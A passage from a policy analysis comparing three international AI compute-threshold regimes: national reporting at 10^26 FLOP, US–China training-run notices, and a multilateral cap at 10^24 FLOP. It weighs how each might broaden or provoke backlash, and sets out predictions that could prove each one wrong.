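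A simple number helps an agreement gain members, as Basel's 8 per cent capital ratio did. Backlash is less likely if the costs fall evenly. An agreement is less likely to broaden if one party can block it, as governments have done at the Conference on Disarmament. An agreement between two countries always has this weakness, since either can end it.

Finally, the parties need a way to update the threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering it when a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than earlier models needed. If one model needed 10^25 FLOP and a later one reached the same score with 4 × 10^24, the threshold would fall by 60 per cent. The parties would first have to agree on the tests. Al Ramiah and colleagues would also add a large safety margin because testing is still unreliable.

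These conditions affect what governments can do once a change in policy makes them want a broader regime, and whether the narrow agreement still exists to build on. They don't make governments want one. The Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspection because Mikhail Gorbachev changed its policy.

| Condition | National reporting at 10^26 | US–China notices above 10^26 | Multilateral cap at 10^24 |
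|---|---|---|---|
| New means of checking | At home only | Some, if each side can test the other's notices | Extensive, but hard to build |
| Domestic reporting bodies | The rule creates them | Needed before it can work | Needed, along with inspectors |
| A number to copy | Yes | Yes | No accepted figure |
| Even costs | Mostly | Doubtful | No |
| Safe from a hostage-taker | Yes | No | Not under a consensus rule |
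| A way to update | Each country decides | Both must agree | Both needed and disputed |

### National reporting at a shared number

In the simplest design, each government would require its own developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP to a national authority, and would have no obligations to other governments. The system would probably gain members, because legislators writing new rules tend to adopt a familiar threshold and developers prefer to count their compute in one way. South Korea has already adopted the number on this basis. Few countries have a company that trains models of that size, so most could pass the rule with almost no burden.

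Each country's domestic politics would determine whether duties became stricter. Once officials receive reports, legislators may ask them to check the figures or may require audits, as Illinois has done with safety frameworks. But a report to the Korean government gives the American government no information, and neither has to concede anything in return for the other's rule. Little in this design would lead to an international licence or cap.

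An international threshold could backfire, most likely by weakening stricter ones. If 10^26 became the international norm, companies could use it to argue that Europe's threshold of 10^25 is too strict. The European Commission might then raise its threshold, which would loosen the rules for some members even as the regime grew.

Later laws would test the prediction. If most of the next ten countries to pass a compute threshold chose figures other than 10^26, or defined training compute in incompatible ways, 10^26 would not be working as a focal point. Copied definitions of training compute would support the prediction better than widespread use of 10^26 alone.

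### Notices between the United States and China

An exchange of notices about training runs above 10^26 FLOP would resemble the second stage that Scher and colleagues describe. It would probably stay narrow for several years. If it grew, the first changes would be small, such as notice before a run instead of after it, or more detail about the chips. Each government would learn whether the other's notices matched its own intelligence, and officials would learn whom to call about a discrepancy. That experience can make a slightly stricter duty acceptable, but it would not help either government much in deciding whether to accept licensing. Other countries might copy the reporting form, as navies copied the American and Soviet rules on incidents at sea.

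The same reporting duty would affect the United States and China differently. Suppose American companies carried out 20 runs a year above the threshold and Chinese companies carried out 3. The United States would have to send far more notices, but each Chinese notice might reveal more, because it would show how much computing power a company had obtained despite American export controls.

Backlash would probably start over notices about computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. VOA reports that under the rule of 16 November, American suppliers need permission to sell advanced chips to data centres that rent Chinese companies more computing power than roughly 330 advanced Nvidia chips provide. If a Chinese notice disclosed a large run on rented chips in Malaysia, American officials could use it to find gaps in their controls. Beijing would then have a reason to send vaguer notices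 or stop sending them. The governments could promise not to use the notices for export controls, but officials would still know what the notices said.

The people involved make it hard to keep export controls separate from the AI talks. In September, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that national-security export controls were "off the table" in the trade talks, according to The Korea Times. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI talks, had spent months pressing for the November chip rule, as the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reports. A Chinese official who wanted to punish him for the rule could withhold notices.

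Even the simpler incident channel was not yet working in mid-November, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to China as Trump Meets Xi*, and senior officials were still contacting each other directly. Domestic politics could slow a more formal system further. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and an analyst quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* thinks this leaves Trump less room to deliver what he promised China. Trump could agree to exchange notices without a vote in Congress, but a new federal duty on companies to supply the information would probably need one.

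The prediction that the exchange would stay narrow would be wrong if the two governments agreed on licences or a cap within about three years, with no serious accident or change of leader to explain it, and used the notices to enforce the new rule. The prediction of backlash would be wrong if the United States tightened its chip controls because of a Chinese notice and China still reported as fully as before. An earlier sign could come on 10 January 2027, when the trade truce ends, according to CNA. If the truce lapses and the AI talks continue anyway, the talks depend less on trade relations than they appear to.

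### A multilateral cap

A cap would be the hardest of the three designs to agree on, but once in force it would create the strongest pressure for further rules. Suppose governments banned training above 10^24 FLOP and monitored runs above 10^22. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, then after just over four years a developer could match the abilities of a 10^24 FLOP model with less than 10^22 FLOP, in a run that nobody was monitoring. The governments would have to lower both thresholds, restrict the research that improves efficiency, or accept that the cap no longer worked.

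This is the functional pressure that Haas and Lindberg described in Europe. Scher and colleagues anticipate it by including limits on research from the start. They also expect pressure to bring in more countries, because they think a cap that only the United States and China obeyed, with no enforcement elsewhere, would probably last a couple of years before the next country caught up. If an outsider tries to build superintelligence, their draft therefore allows members to use sanctions, then sabotage and, as a last resort, military force. Countries that had never accepted the cap could easily see it as a threat.

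Some countries would also give up much more than others. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead. A country with no advanced developers would give up much less, and might gain if the leaders shared access to existing models. Under the draft, every council member would have to agree to any change to the main text, so any member could block a weaker cap or a stronger one. The agreement's technical body could revise the detailed definitions and methods more easily, though the council could veto its changes.

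Much of the backlash would come before anyone signed an agreement. People who oppose a cap may also oppose reporting because it would make a cap easier to enforce. R Street, for example, advises avoiding even "verifiable metrics." Campaigning for a cap could therefore make modest reporting rules harder to pass.

If governments accepted a cap before they had any system for exchanging reports, that would show that reporting doesn't have to come first. A cap that worked for five years without new limits on chips or research would be evidence against the prediction of functional pressure. The claim about backlash is easier to test because national legislatures are already considering reporting rules. If legislatures facing strong campaigns for a cap pass these rules more readily than others, the claim is probably wrong, and the demand for a cap may be making reporting look moderate.
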